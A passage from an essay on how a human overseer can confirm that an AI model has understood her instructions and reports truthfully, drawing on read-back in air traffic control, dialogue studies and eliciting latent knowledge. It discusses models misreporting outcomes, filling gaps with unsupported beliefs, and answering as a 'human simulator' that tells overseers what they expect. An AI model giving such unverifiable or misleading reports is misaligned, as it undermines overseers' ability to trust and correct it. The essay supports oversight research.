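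Read-back suits headings and altitudes because "two five zero" means the same thing to both parties. In research that Clark and Brennan describe, callers to British directory enquiries also repeated telephone numbers word for word more than 70 percent of the time. People usually confirm references to objects in other ways, such as by offering a different description. When one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park," the other asks whether the speaker means Joe Wright.

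If the workshop model replied, "Moving that one away from the edge," it would repeat the overseer's words and still take the jar. She could stop it if it instead replied, "Moving the glass jar, four centimeters from the front edge," and waited. For instructions like this one, agreed checks can make up for much of what the model can't see.

An overseer can also divide a long instruction into parts. Clark and Brennan describe an expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump. The expert first asks for the small spout shaped like the tip of an oil can, and waits for an "okay" before explaining where to put it. "Okay" would be too weak a reply from a model, because the model could say it even if it had the wrong part in mind. The model should describe the part in its own words.

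The comparison with air traffic control helps less when the model is the one reporting. A controller can catch a wrong heading because she knows which heading she gave, and her radar later shows whether the aircraft turned. If the model reports that the jar is intact, the overseer has no original message to compare with the report. She needs separate evidence, like the controller's radar, which she can get by opening the gripper log or picking up the jar and looking at it.

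### Images, confirmation and new words

Another remedy is to give the model images. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, provide some evidence of what is lost without them. They used recordings of pairs in which a director with an incomplete map guided a searcher through a set of rooms by voice. Three language models and two people worked from the dialogue alone and noted what each partner believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared these notes with those of people who had also watched video of the search.

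Without the video, the people's notes on six dialogues contained 958 contradictions, more than any model's. But the people added only 233 beliefs that the evidence didn't support, while the models added between 446 and 1,510. The models seem to have been more likely to fill gaps with something plausible.

These counts are rough because language models made the comparisons. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, only 52 percent of the mistakes a model had attributed to the people were real. The models are also old now. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that maps or images would help, but they didn't test this. Pairs of people and GPT-4.1 did solve more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress, so images probably help with some tasks. But in the basket experiment, a model with images still lost track of what it and its partner had agreed to call things.

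Confirmation is easier to add. In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) propose eleven criteria for AI systems that converse well. These include tracking what words like "here" refer to, managing common ground, keeping conversations separate and remembering earlier ones. The two that matter most for oversight are that the system should point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve them, and that users should be able to ask how the system understands the current context.

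Sterken and Kirkpatrick give examples such as a user asking, "What do you think my goal is here?" and a system asking, "Just to confirm, you want examples relevant to Southeast Asia?" They doubt that current models can fully meet their criteria, partly because a model can lose track of the conversation if it remembers too little and mix up topics if it remembers too much. Some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they write that users can't get a model to be sarcastic without circumventing its safeguards, but current models will be sarcastic on request.

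They offer these confirmations as proposals and don't test them. Models ask more questions when told to, but not necessarily at useful moments. An overseer who has to confirm every small step will probably start approving without reading. It would make more sense to ask for confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo and for words like "that," whose meaning depends on something the model can't see.

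Asking a model about its understanding also works better when the overseer already knows the right answer. She knows her own goal, so she can tell at once if the model has it wrong. But if she asks what the model has concluded from the gripper log, she again has to wonder whether it is answering as a direct translator or a human simulator.

Finally, people could invent words for things that models detect but that have no name yet. Christiano and colleagues regard the mismatch between a model's concepts and people's as a crucial part of eliciting latent knowledge. Translating between them is sometimes simple. For example, a model might record what is at every point in space, which is enough to work out whether a person would say a diamond is "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack." Translation is harder when people have no matching concept.

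Suppose the gripper log contains a complicated pattern that tends to come before an object slips, and the model and the overseer agree to call it a "loose grip." People and models can learn to share new names for pictures, but the overseer can't see this pattern, so she would have to test the name by the pattern's consequences. She could tug at objects after the model reports a loose grip and after it reports a firm one. If the first group comes free much more often, she has good reason to rely on the term without reading the log. If she couldn't observe a pattern's consequences either, she couldn't run this test and would have to take the model's reports of that pattern on trust.
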